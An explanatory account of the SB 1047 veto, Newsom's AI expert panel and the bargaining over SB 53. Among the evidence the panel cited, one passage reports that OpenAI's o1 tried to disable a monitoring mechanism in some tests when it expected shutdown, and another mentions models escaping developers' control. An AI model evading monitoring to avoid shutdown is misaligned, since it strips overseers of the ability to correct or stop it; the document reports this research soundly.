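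The supporters also disagreed about the danger. The comedian Adam Conover said in his video for the bill that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", although he thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. Hinton and Bengio would probably not have described it that way. The coalition held together despite these differences because everyone in it wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Opponents could have used the differences to argue that the actors simply disliked AI. But the differences probably did not affect the outcome, since Newsom had to judge one fixed text whatever people's reasons for supporting it.

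### Who could reach Newsom in private

In mid-September Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but very few of the people who signed letters could expect to speak with him by phone.

The industry had a better chance of persuading the governor. Insiders lobbied his office heavily during the month he had to decide, KQED reported. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names one of the lobbyists, Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom Andreessen Horowitz hired, and describes the investor Ron Conway as close to both Newsom and Pelosi. The article is an angry opinion piece by a supporter of the bill, so its account of who had influence with whom deserves some caution, but the hiring of Kinney is a plain factual claim.

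Among SB 1047's supporters, SAG-AFTRA had the best access to Newsom. A photograph the union published shows him signing a bill next to its president, Fran Drescher, who later signed the Hollywood letter. She or her colleagues could have raised SB 1047 with him that day, though nobody has reported that they did. Abrams, as a donor, could perhaps have reached him by phone too. The lab employees were in the weakest position because they had only a public statement and any press coverage it received, while their employers could send lobbyists to the governor's office.

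By the time the actors published their letter, Newsom had also begun to explain his doubts in public. Speaking with Marc Benioff, the billionaire founder of Salesforce, at the company's conference, he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. The campaign had answers to both points in the academics' letter.

### What supporters thought they had lacked

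After the veto, most supporters blamed the industry's power. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attributed the defeat to the "deep pocketed tech industry", and Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called it the result of an industry pressure campaign. Nunes, in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, wrote that NOW did not expect such arguments from a progressive leader. Some in the AI safety movement were more self-critical and thought the investors had spent decades building political influence, while their own movement was too young to have earned any favours from the governor.

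Wiener complained more specifically in the sponsors' press release that he "would have welcomed this input" from Newsom's office while there was still time to change the bill. He had reasons to shift the blame, but his complaint fits Calvin's account of the August amendments, which did not mention the governor's office. If Wiener was right, the campaign needed more early private conversations with Newsom's staff, and more signatures in September could not have made up for the lack of them. Most of the unions, actors and lab employees spoke up after the legislature had finished amending the bill.

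## 29 September 2024: the veto and its possible reasons

Newsom's office may not have told Wiener what it wanted, but Newsom himself had hinted at it in public. He had warned against overregulating AI as early as May 2024, at a generative AI symposium he had requested, according to a CalMatters report carried by Lookout.

Newsom discussed SB 1047 with Marc Benioff at the Salesforce conference on 17 September, eight days after the bill reached him. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He thought that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly damage the state's competitiveness, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". He worried about SB 1047's "chilling effect" on open-source developers and, according to TechCrunch's *Governor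 Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), its "outsized impact". He also said, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?"

Bettors took this as bad news. Zvi noted that the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent that day.

Newsom sounded less settled when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times that month. He had just listened backstage to two leading figures in AI argue about whether he should sign. He recounted that one said "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". He said the bill had "created its own weather system", and that his decision would depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was.

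Taken literally, this would make private access decisive, but it is unlikely that a single late phone call settled the matter. A governor whom both sides are still lobbying has good reason to sound open to persuasion, and his remarks to Benioff had already leaned towards a veto. In their POLITICO article, which the Center for AI Policy (2024) cites by its original title, *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill*, White and Korte call the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year".

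### The veto message and the supporters' replies

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September. In his message, published by the Office of the Governor of California, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He asked whether the law should single out models by the cost and computing needed to train them, as the bill did, or by the risks they pose. He thought the bill's approach could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse.

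Newsom was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, so a dangerous ability may spread to models too cheap for SB 1047 to cover. But the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Zvi quotes, pointed out good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups. Another supporter, Michael Cohen, suggested starting with the big models and extending the law later.

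The gap Newsom described was also a reason to add rules for small models rather than reject the rules for large ones. A partial law could make people complacent and so delay a better one, but the veto left models of every size without the bill's safeguards. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use AI. He said it took no account of whether a system worked in a "high-risk environment", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The reporters Fritz and Rana gave the example of a small model that may help run an electrical grid and a large one that may answer customer service questions.

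Zvi replied that the bill addressed whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict its functions, because once a capable general model is public, people can put it to any use. Newsom's approach makes sense for discrimination or medical errors, where the harm depends on where someone installs the system. It makes much less sense for the deliberate attacks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since the attacker chooses the use and will not obey rules about it.

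Some critics of SB 1047 disliked this part of the message too. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, warned that regulating uses could become very burdensome. He cited an order from Newsom that already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Such a rule would affect far more small businesses than SB 1047, which covered only a few developers.

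The third objection was about evidence. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". But he would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a study of how their capabilities are developing. He announced an expert panel to carry one out.

Zvi found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill mainly required developers to adopt safety protocols and follow them. Its mandatory tests would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Newsom still had a case for studying the subject first, since even Anthropic thought nobody yet knew the best practices. But anyone who refuses to wait for a catastrophe has to act on forecasts at some point, and Newsom did not explain how much evidence would be enough.

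Newsom also rejected an argument common among opponents, including OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo, that California should leave the matter to the federal government. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no role for the state in the national security risks of AI, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom didn't mention open source in his veto message, though it had been his most specific worry twelve days earlier. Zvi accused him of inconsistency for first fearing the bill's effect on "the little guy" and then complaining that it left out small models. The two objections are compatible, because a law could discourage Meta from publishing its large models and still miss a dangerous small one. But people who fear that a law will chill innovation don't usually want it to cover more developers, so the message probably leaves out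 some of his reasons.

### How people reacted

Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just written that small models might need regulating too. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, joked that California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to coordinate.

Google thanked Newsom for helping California to lead in "responsible AI tools", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on "well-defined areas of public interest such as deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy", a list that omits the catastrophic risks the bill addressed. CalChamber said SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation". White and Korte also report praise from the prominent investors Ron Conway, Garry Tan of Y Combinator and Reid Hoffman, a large Democratic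 donor.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke more favorably of the bill than Amodei had in August. He called it "a promising first step" and said its core elements, safety plans and some way of checking that companies follow them, were a prerequisite for a thriving industry. But he welcomed Newsom's stated wish to find the right rules, which kept the company on good terms with the governor.

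Wiener said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Accountable Tech, which had run the petition for the bill, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Dan Hendrycks, whose centre had co-sponsored the bill, thought it "disgraceful" that opponents had spread misinformation, but he believed the fight had brought AI safety into the mainstream and made developers more aware that they were already expected by law to take reasonable care.

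The thanks from companies and investors show that they were pleased with the veto, but give little evidence of whether any of them had changed Newsom's mind.

### Did Newsom simply disagree with the bill?

Newsom was wary of regulation long before SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times traces his interest in government partly to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he complained about how slowly governments adopt new technology. He vetoed a 2023 bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. He announced his veto of a second version the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

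Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Labor Federation, said Newsom believes that "even smart regulations" get in the way of going fast. Jim Wunderman of the Bay Area Council, a business coalition that had asked for the veto, described the same motive more favorably. He told White and Korte that Newsom was trying to push AI forward and that the bill "would have put the brakes on it". Gonzalez and Wunderman wanted different things from the governor, so their agreement is better evidence of his reasons than either opinion alone.

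But Newsom did not reject every bill the industry disliked. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for minors, over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, whose members include the largest technology companies. In 2022 he had signed a law on children's privacy online, and when NetChoice sued to block it, he complained directly to technology executives. Dee Dee Myers, who ran his office of business development, said he wanted "smart regulations", but the bills he signed are better evidence of his position than that vague phrase.

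*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) says that Newsom signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, but it lists 18. Nine of the 18 deal with digitally faked or altered people, including replicas of performers, election deepfakes and sexual images. Most of the others are about disclosure, health care, privacy or schools.

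One of the 18, SB 896, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties. Newsom was therefore willing to have the state study catastrophic risks, but not yet to make developers responsible for preventing them.

This pattern fits his distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks quite well. Deepfakes already had victims, while nobody had yet used AI to cause the kind of disaster SB 1047 defined. It fits his concern for open source less well. AB 2013, which he also signed, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a description of its training data. Zvi pointed out that the law does not exempt open models and also covers people who modify them. Publishing a description is a much smaller burden than liability for a catastrophe,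 so Newsom could consistently accept one and refuse the other. But he evidently did not think open-source developers should be exempt from all new duties.

### The state budget

California relies heavily on income tax from its wealthiest residents. White and Korte write that the technology industry's booms and busts had recently helped swing the budget from a huge surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told them Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that faced so much organised local opposition, "let alone from the industry" responsible for the sharpest swings in tax revenue. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress also said Newsom was mindful of the sector's importance to the budget and the social programmes the budget funds.

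Newsom himself said something very close to this, which supports the explanation, but SB 1047 covered so few companies that the explanation is less convincing. Zvi looked for signs of the expected damage in the stock market, but share prices of companies such as Nvidia did not move noticeably on 17 September, when the bill's chances fell by 26 percentage points, or on the Monday after the veto. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to affect the industry substantially.

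That is too strong. Suppose investors had thought the law would cut Nvidia's value by 4 per cent. A 26-point fall in the bill's chances should then have raised the share price by about 1 per cent, and Nvidia's shares often move by more than that in a day for no clear reason. The test can rule out a disaster for the industry but not a moderate cost. It also doesn't cover private startups, whose founders and investors would pay capital gains tax to California if their companies succeeded. In any case, Newsom only had to believe the bill might drive away some of this tax revenue, and many people were telling him it would.

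### Donors and a possible presidential run

More than half a dozen technology executives each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Conway. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that a politician planning to run for president "in the next four to eight years" would be scared of angering such donors. She was describing the incentives of politicians in general and did not claim to know what Newsom was thinking.

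Piper went further and wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists", but she offered no evidence of a bargain. Her best argument was that his official reason was implausible, which shows at most that he had another reason, and that reason need not have been money.

Ambition also gave Newsom reasons to sign. J.J. Abrams was a donor too, and a Democrat running for president would want the support of unions such as the SEIU. Ambition predicts the veto only if Newsom cared more about investors than about actors and unions. That is plausible, because Conway and his allies cared intensely about this bill, while most union members had probably never heard of it.

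In KQED's *California Blinks*, the political scientist Thad Kousser offered a less cynical explanation. He said that Newsom thinks about how people will judge him in five or ten years, and was hoping to be "on the right side of history". But that hope could also have been a reason to sign the bill.

Newsom's later conduct doesn't settle why he vetoed the bill either. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order dealt with independent auditors and kill switches, which were both in the bill he had vetoed. *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, connects the order to the next presidential election, since other likely Democratic candidates were also calling for tougher rules.

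By then, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the two auditing bills whose implementation the order sped up. A governor who wanted to avoid a fight with the leading companies could therefore have vetoed SB 1047 and issued the order two years later. A governor who had sincerely been waiting for better evidence of danger could have done the same, because that summer's AI incidents had provided some.

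### Friends in the industry

Newsom came to know many technology leaders while he was a supervisor and then mayor of San Francisco. The Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin attended his wedding in 2008, and Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. These ties gave people in the industry easier access to him than most of the bill's supporters had, and he may have found warnings about the bill more convincing when they came from friends.

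But Newsom had the same friends when he signed SB 976, which Google's trade association opposed. The friendships cannot explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other, unless his friends felt much more strongly about SB 1047. Neither Bloomberg nor the Los Angeles Times attributes an opinion on SB 1047 to Benioff, and Newsom's criticism of the bill on Benioff's stage does not show what Benioff thought of it.

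### Members of Congress and divided allies

*Governor Newsom vetoes sweeping AI regulation SB 1047*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers named lobbying and opposition from California's members of Congress as key factors. The members' letters made the veto easier for Newsom to defend politically, but his veto message is evidence that he did not simply take their advice. Two of them had asked California to defer to Congress, and he explicitly reserved the right not to. If he had mainly wanted to please Lofgren and Pelosi, he could have used their federal argument without losing anything.

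The members may have mattered more for showing how badly the bill had split Newsom's allies. He told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had "divided so many folks". Cutler called him "actually quite risk-averse", and Kousser suggested that people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effects and decided to "err on the side of caution".

If companies left California, voters would notice within a few years, while a disaster might never come or might come after Newsom had left office. Caution was therefore a reason to veto the bill, though it could have been a reason to sign if he had thought a catastrophe was likely soon. A veto was also easier to undo, because Wiener could return with another bill in a few months, whereas the legislature would have had to amend a law that companies had already started complying with. Caution explains both the veto and the promise of further legislation,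 which Newsom would not have needed to make if he had thought the whole idea was bad.

### Why did his office not negotiate?

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill moved through the legislature. Wiener himself had met with critics of the bill, including Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and the large technology companies.

Governors do not have to negotiate over every bill, and Newsom avoids commenting publicly on most of them, but he could bargain over technology bills when he chose to. In his veto message on the second truck bill, he said he had offered several amendments that its backers had not accepted. If he had seriously wanted SB 1047 to cover smaller models, his office could have asked Wiener for that in the spring.

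There are at least two innocent explanations. Newsom's staff may not have worked out what they wanted in time, because the subject was technical and the text kept changing. He may also have hoped that the legislature would kill the bill and spare him the decision. Neither explanation fits well with the confident objections in the veto message, but a governor's staff can work out the reasons for a veto in the last few weeks before the decision.

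Ball suspected that Newsom had also timed the announcement to avoid attention, since the San Francisco 49ers were playing that afternoon. The timing is weak evidence of that, because Newsom had only one day left to decide and was still dealing with other bills.

### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence weighs against three explanations for the veto. Newsom's reason was probably not that SB 1047 covered too few models, since he had recently worried about its chilling effect and had not asked Wiener to extend it. He did not accept the argument that AI safety should be left to Congress. He also did not do whatever technology companies wanted, since he signed SB 976, which they opposed.

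Concern for the industry, concern for tax revenue, fear of donors and ordinary caution are much harder to tell apart. The same people who could withhold donations were also warning that the bill would hurt the economy. A governor would have vetoed it whether he believed their warnings or doubted them but feared the people making them. Newsom could easily have had both motives, and he may not have known which was stronger. Insiders' accounts do not help much, because Newsom's aides stressed his wish for balance while people close to the bill stressed money and power.

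SB 976 is the most useful comparison because the companies' interests and the state's economic interests were further apart. Large technology firms opposed the bill, but limits on children's social media feeds were unlikely to drive AI startups out of California, and Newsom signed it. This is some evidence that he was worried about the economy and not just about offending rich companies. The evidence is weak because protecting children is popular with voters and the investors who fought SB 1047 were not the main opponents of SB 976.

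## October 2024 to July 2025: the governor's experts and the fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

Newsom announced the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models on the day of the veto, which moved the argument from the legislature to a panel he had chosen. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group's *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) promised a draft in early 2025, a round of public comment, and a final report for the governor and the legislature by the summer.

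Supporters of SB 1047 distrusted the panel because of Li. She had publicly opposed the bill, and her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and two other investment firms, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of designing guardrails, and that she doubted anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it was crucial for the effort to include a range of people. That was a reasonable defence of the panel, but it did not address her financial tie to Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill.

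Li and Chayes also knew the governor. They had appeared on stage with him at a 2024 summit on generative AI, where he asked whether that year's election might be the last free and fair one. Both took the danger seriously, and Chayes said it was possible, according to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*.

Some of the bill's opponents also seemed ready to let academics lead the debate on regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had fought SB 1047, told a conference in December that he was tired of venture capitalists leading it, since he "clearly" had a bias (Fortune (2024)).

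### The March draft and its readers

The panel published a 41-page draft on 18 March 2025, and CalMatters found people on both sides who liked it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, praised the panel for surveying existing laws so that new ones would not duplicate them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, wanted more specific proposals but called the draft "progress". The draft imposed no duties on anyone, which made it easier for them to agree.

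Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group that had co-sponsored three bills on AI and elections, thought this vagueness was the main problem. He saw the draft as mostly advice for California to wait and see, and thought it might slow down bills on already well-documented harms.

Anyone could comment until 8 April, and the panel received more than 60 submissions. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, and the AI Alliance, in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, were among those that published their comments. The panel summarised the submissions without names, so changes in the text usually can't be traced to a particular company or group.

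The draft also had 24 named expert reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig. Both had written to Newsom as outsiders in 2024 to support SB 1047, and were now advising his panel. Another reviewer was Jason Elliott, whom Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI* had listed in 2024 as Newsom's deputy chief of staff. The panel gave no affiliation for him, and nobody has reported what he said about the draft. But his inclusion suggests that people close to the governor had a chance to object before the draft became public.

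### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They said they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. Their general approach was "trust but verify". They argued that the state should use what developers know, because developers know the most about their own models, but that outsiders need a way to check it.

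The panel defended the second half of the slogan with two historical examples. Tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain, and oil companies had done much the same with climate change. The panel added that it was not accusing AI companies of similar motives, and noted that many of them already published safety frameworks, a point some commenters on the draft had pressed.

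The panel also had to decide what counts as evidence, because Newsom had refused to accept SB 1047 without an "empirical trajectory analysis". It defined evidence much more broadly than his veto message had implied, accepting modelling, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

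The panel relied heavily on an international scientific report led by Bengio for its account of the technology, and added developments since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test co-written by Dan Hendrycks, whose centre had co-sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5 per cent of the time when the scenario suggested that it would be shut down. The panel thought that such experiments probably showed no immediate danger. Much of the evidence that Newsom had asked for came from researchers who had wanted him to sign SB 1047.

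### What the panel recommended

The panel wanted developers to publish more about their safety and security practices, their training data and the tests they run before release. It cited an index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 47 per cent for openness about risks, 31 per cent for openness about measures to reduce them and 15 per cent for openness about the effects of their models after release. It argued that companies already produce much of this information for internal use, so publishing it would cost them little.

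The panel called outside assessment "essential" because developers cannot find every flaw themselves and have a commercial interest in the results. Its most concrete proposal was a "safe harbor" for independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service let them ban people who test their models for dangers, and the panel wanted the law to protect such research when it served the public interest. The panel praised third-party audits but did not say who should have to undergo one, or how often. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) overstates the panel's position by treating mandatory evaluations as a settled matter.

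Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report that someone has broken the law. A company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so the panel suggested covering good-faith reports about a wider range of conduct. It also raised the possibility of protecting contractors.

It proposed that developers be required to report incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. It advised the state to define reportable events narrowly at first, so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones, and to widen the definition as it learned more. After the public comments, the panel strengthened its advice to start narrow. SB 53 followed that advice, and its definition may have been too narrow. By September 2026, Newsom was asking his agencies how to extend reporting to models that escape their developers' control, Kuang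 reported.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53 after its July 2025 expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Written plan before training; redacted copy published | Publish practices and test results | Publish redacted plans and risk evaluations |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Audits, but not until 2030 |
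| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Possibly contractors; more than breaches of law | Employees and contractors |
| Liability for catastrophes | Duty of reasonable care | No recommendation | None added |
| Shutdown and release | Shutdown ability; no release of unreasonably dangerous models | No recommendation | No such duties |

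Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* claimed that the panel's advice "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had just vetoed. This is true of the parts of SB 1047 that would have produced information, but not of the parts that developers and investors had fought hardest, which would have stopped a company from doing something dangerous or made it pay afterwards.

The most conspicuous omission is liability. The panel did not say when a developer should have to pay for a disaster, even though *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), sent to the panel, had a section on liability and insurance. The panel wrote at length about lawsuits against tobacco companies, but mainly as an expensive result of secrecy that openness could help AI companies avoid.

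### Was Newsom right about size?

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. The panel partly agreed and recommended against using training compute as the only threshold, because it doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. Developers were also getting better results by using more compute when models answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. The panel strengthened this criticism after the public comments, although commenters had disagreed about whether to keep compute thresholds.

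The panel still saw a role for compute thresholds. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The panel thought the thresholds might work best as a simple first filter, followed by a closer look at the models that exceed them. It preferred to judge models by their dangerous abilities or actual effects, but acknowledged that there was no agreement yet on which tests to trust.

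The panel's analysis points to another problem with Newsom's alternative. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and how people use it only after releasing it. So unlike SB 1047, a law that applies only to models with proven dangerous abilities cannot require precautions before training.

The panel also warned against relying on the usual measures of company size, because a small firm like China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. But it allowed that a revenue-based exemption might make sense if the aim was to protect startups. SB 53 ended up with both compute and revenue thresholds, so on this question the law followed the experts less closely than its supporters implied.

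### Congress considers a ban

In May 2025, while the panel was finishing its work, the House passed a Republican budget bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. According to Jackson, its sponsors argued that one national framework would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but the bill contained no such framework.

OpenAI had asked the Trump administration in March to relieve AI companies of state rules, and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted Congress to override those rules. Anthropic again disagreed, and Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times in June that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt and that Congress should require frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, Encode, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media also opposed the ban.

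In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The lopsided vote exaggerates senators' support for state regulation. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban was bound to fail, and its supporters had little reason to vote for it. A senator could also think that ten years was too long, or that a budget bill was the wrong place for the ban, and still want Congress to override state laws later. The Trump administration tried again with an executive order in December.

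The attempt to ban state AI laws weakened the best argument against a California law, which was that AI safety was a job for the federal government. OpenAI, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had all made that argument in 2024, when it was possible to believe that federal rules were on their way. The proposed ban made that much harder to believe, because it would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules. Its defeat removed the immediate risk that Congress would cancel whatever California passed.

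The panel also paid more attention to federal policy after March, and expanded its discussion of how state and federal rules interact in the final version of its report. It noted that weaker federal regulation had once blocked states' efforts against tobacco. Jackson described the panel as disparaging the proposed ban, but the passage she quoted says that careful state policy can avoid a patchwork of rules while still keeping residents safe, and does not mention the ban.

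The ban's failure helped both sides. Without a national rule to protect them, companies could complain more forcefully about having to comply with many state laws, and Transformer reports that they did so to Wiener's office that summer.

### Wiener waits, then expands the bill

Wiener did not try to revive SB 1047 when he introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The version the Senate passed in May protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned for CalCompute. No senator voted against it, which is unsurprising because these were the two parts of SB 1047 that even Lofgren and Eshoo had supported.

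When the draft appeared in March, Wiener praised it and told CalMatters that his office was considering which of its recommendations to put into SB 53. But he left them out of the bill until after the Senate had voted, the panel had finished and the federal ban had failed. Nobody has reported that he planned this sequence, and he may just have wanted to see the final text. When the final recommendations arrived, SB 53 was already halfway through the legislature, and his opponents had found little in it to attack that spring.

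Senator Scott Wiener announced the expansion of SB 53 on 9 July. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the governor's working group in its full title and quoted the group's warning that evidence of danger had grown since March. The expanded bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the Attorney General. Wiener said these duties would make the companies' existing voluntary promises binding, and he cited the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a federal ban on state AI laws as support for accountability.

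The announcement acknowledged that the panel had endorsed no specific legislation. By September, Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* had dropped this caveat and said the bill "enacts recommendations" of the governor's experts. That was a fair summary of the main provisions, and it was also good tactics, because opponents who called the bill reckless had to explain why the governor's advisers had recommended something so similar. In July, Wiener still called the text a work in progress, and the companies had two months left to bargain over it.

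### Delay, private channel or face-saver?

Stein and Harris (2025) argued in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that the panel was a delay. Harris had reviewed the March draft. They compared the panel to tobacco and oil companies' use of calls for further study to put off regulation. They also noted that the final version arrived more than halfway through the legislative year without guidance on liability, and predicted that lawmakers would make little progress on liability before 2026.

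They were right about liability, but the rest of the comparison fits badly. The panel kept to its timetable, finished in time for Wiener to use its work that summer, and argued that the opportunity to set good rules "may not remain open indefinitely", which people who want to delay a law do not usually say. The veto delayed California's law by a year, and the panel probably kept the delay from lasting longer.

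The process was partly an inside channel. Newsom chose the leaders, one of his former aides reviewed the draft, and companies could submit comments that the public never saw. But supporters of SB 1047 could use it too, and it produced a published document. Wiener had complained in 2024 that the governor's office never told him what it wanted. Now he had more than 40 pages from Newsom's chosen experts, which were at least a good guide to what Newsom could accept without embarrassment.

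The panel was most useful to Newsom as a way to change course. He had said he rejected SB 1047 for lack of evidence, and his experts reported that the evidence had grown since then. That let him sign a law on frontier models without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. Li's earlier opposition to SB 1047 made this easier, because nobody could say Newsom had packed the panel with the bill's supporters. He may not have intended this in September 2024, when he may simply have wanted something constructive to announce alongside an unpopular veto.

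In November 2026, two months after ordering his agencies to propose new AI safety rules, the governor released advice from a second group of experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the 2025 draft. The group recommended requiring independent testing and giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

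## July to September 2025: the bargaining over SB 53

Wiener began the bargaining over the expanded SB 53 by writing to several of the companies it would regulate to ask for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to a July Politico report that the San Francisco Public Press cites. In 2024 he had complained that two of his loudest critics never sent him a detailed alternative, and this time he asked early enough to use the answers.

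The bill's supporters also worked more quietly than SB 1047's had the year before. The one new sponsor, the Secure AI Project, relied mainly on the report by the governor's own expert working group. Its letter of support, which an Assembly floor analysis quotes, matches the main duties in SB 53 to passages in that report. Encode brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento in late August, a small effort compared with the thousands of calls supporters had made to the governor's office for SB 1047.

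### July: the bill becomes stricter

The Assembly privacy committee first strengthened the bill, which was later weakened. On 16 July Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments, which its staff explain in their July analysis. Large developers would have to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2030, a start date that gave the small AI auditing industry time to grow. They would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but would not be required to have that ability. They would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat. The staff cited the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had just passed, which included audits and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

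As a concession to smaller companies, the same amendments limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue as well as a model above the computing threshold. For the revenue figure, the staff cited Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules, published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. This is the clearest trace of a single company in the text of SB 53, and the source is a public document rather than a meeting.

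### Where the companies stood

Anthropic also helped in private, providing what Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, described to the San Francisco Public Press as "technical assistance". Nobody has said what this involved, and it could mean correcting a definition or drafting a whole clause.

On 8 September Anthropic became the first frontier developer to endorse the bill. Its letter, which the final Assembly floor analysis quotes at length, says that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies or similar documents, and that SB 53 would make this a legal duty. Without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

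The letter's best argument is about competition. If the leading companies already did most of what SB 53 required, the law would change little at first but would make it harder for them to stop. As in 2024, Anthropic had a commercial interest in binding its rivals, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The letter describes confidential summaries of risk assessments, a provision added to the bill only on 5 September, so Anthropic was endorsing the text after its last round of cuts. The company had worked with Wiener's office for some time but did not back the bill publicly until it could see the final wording.

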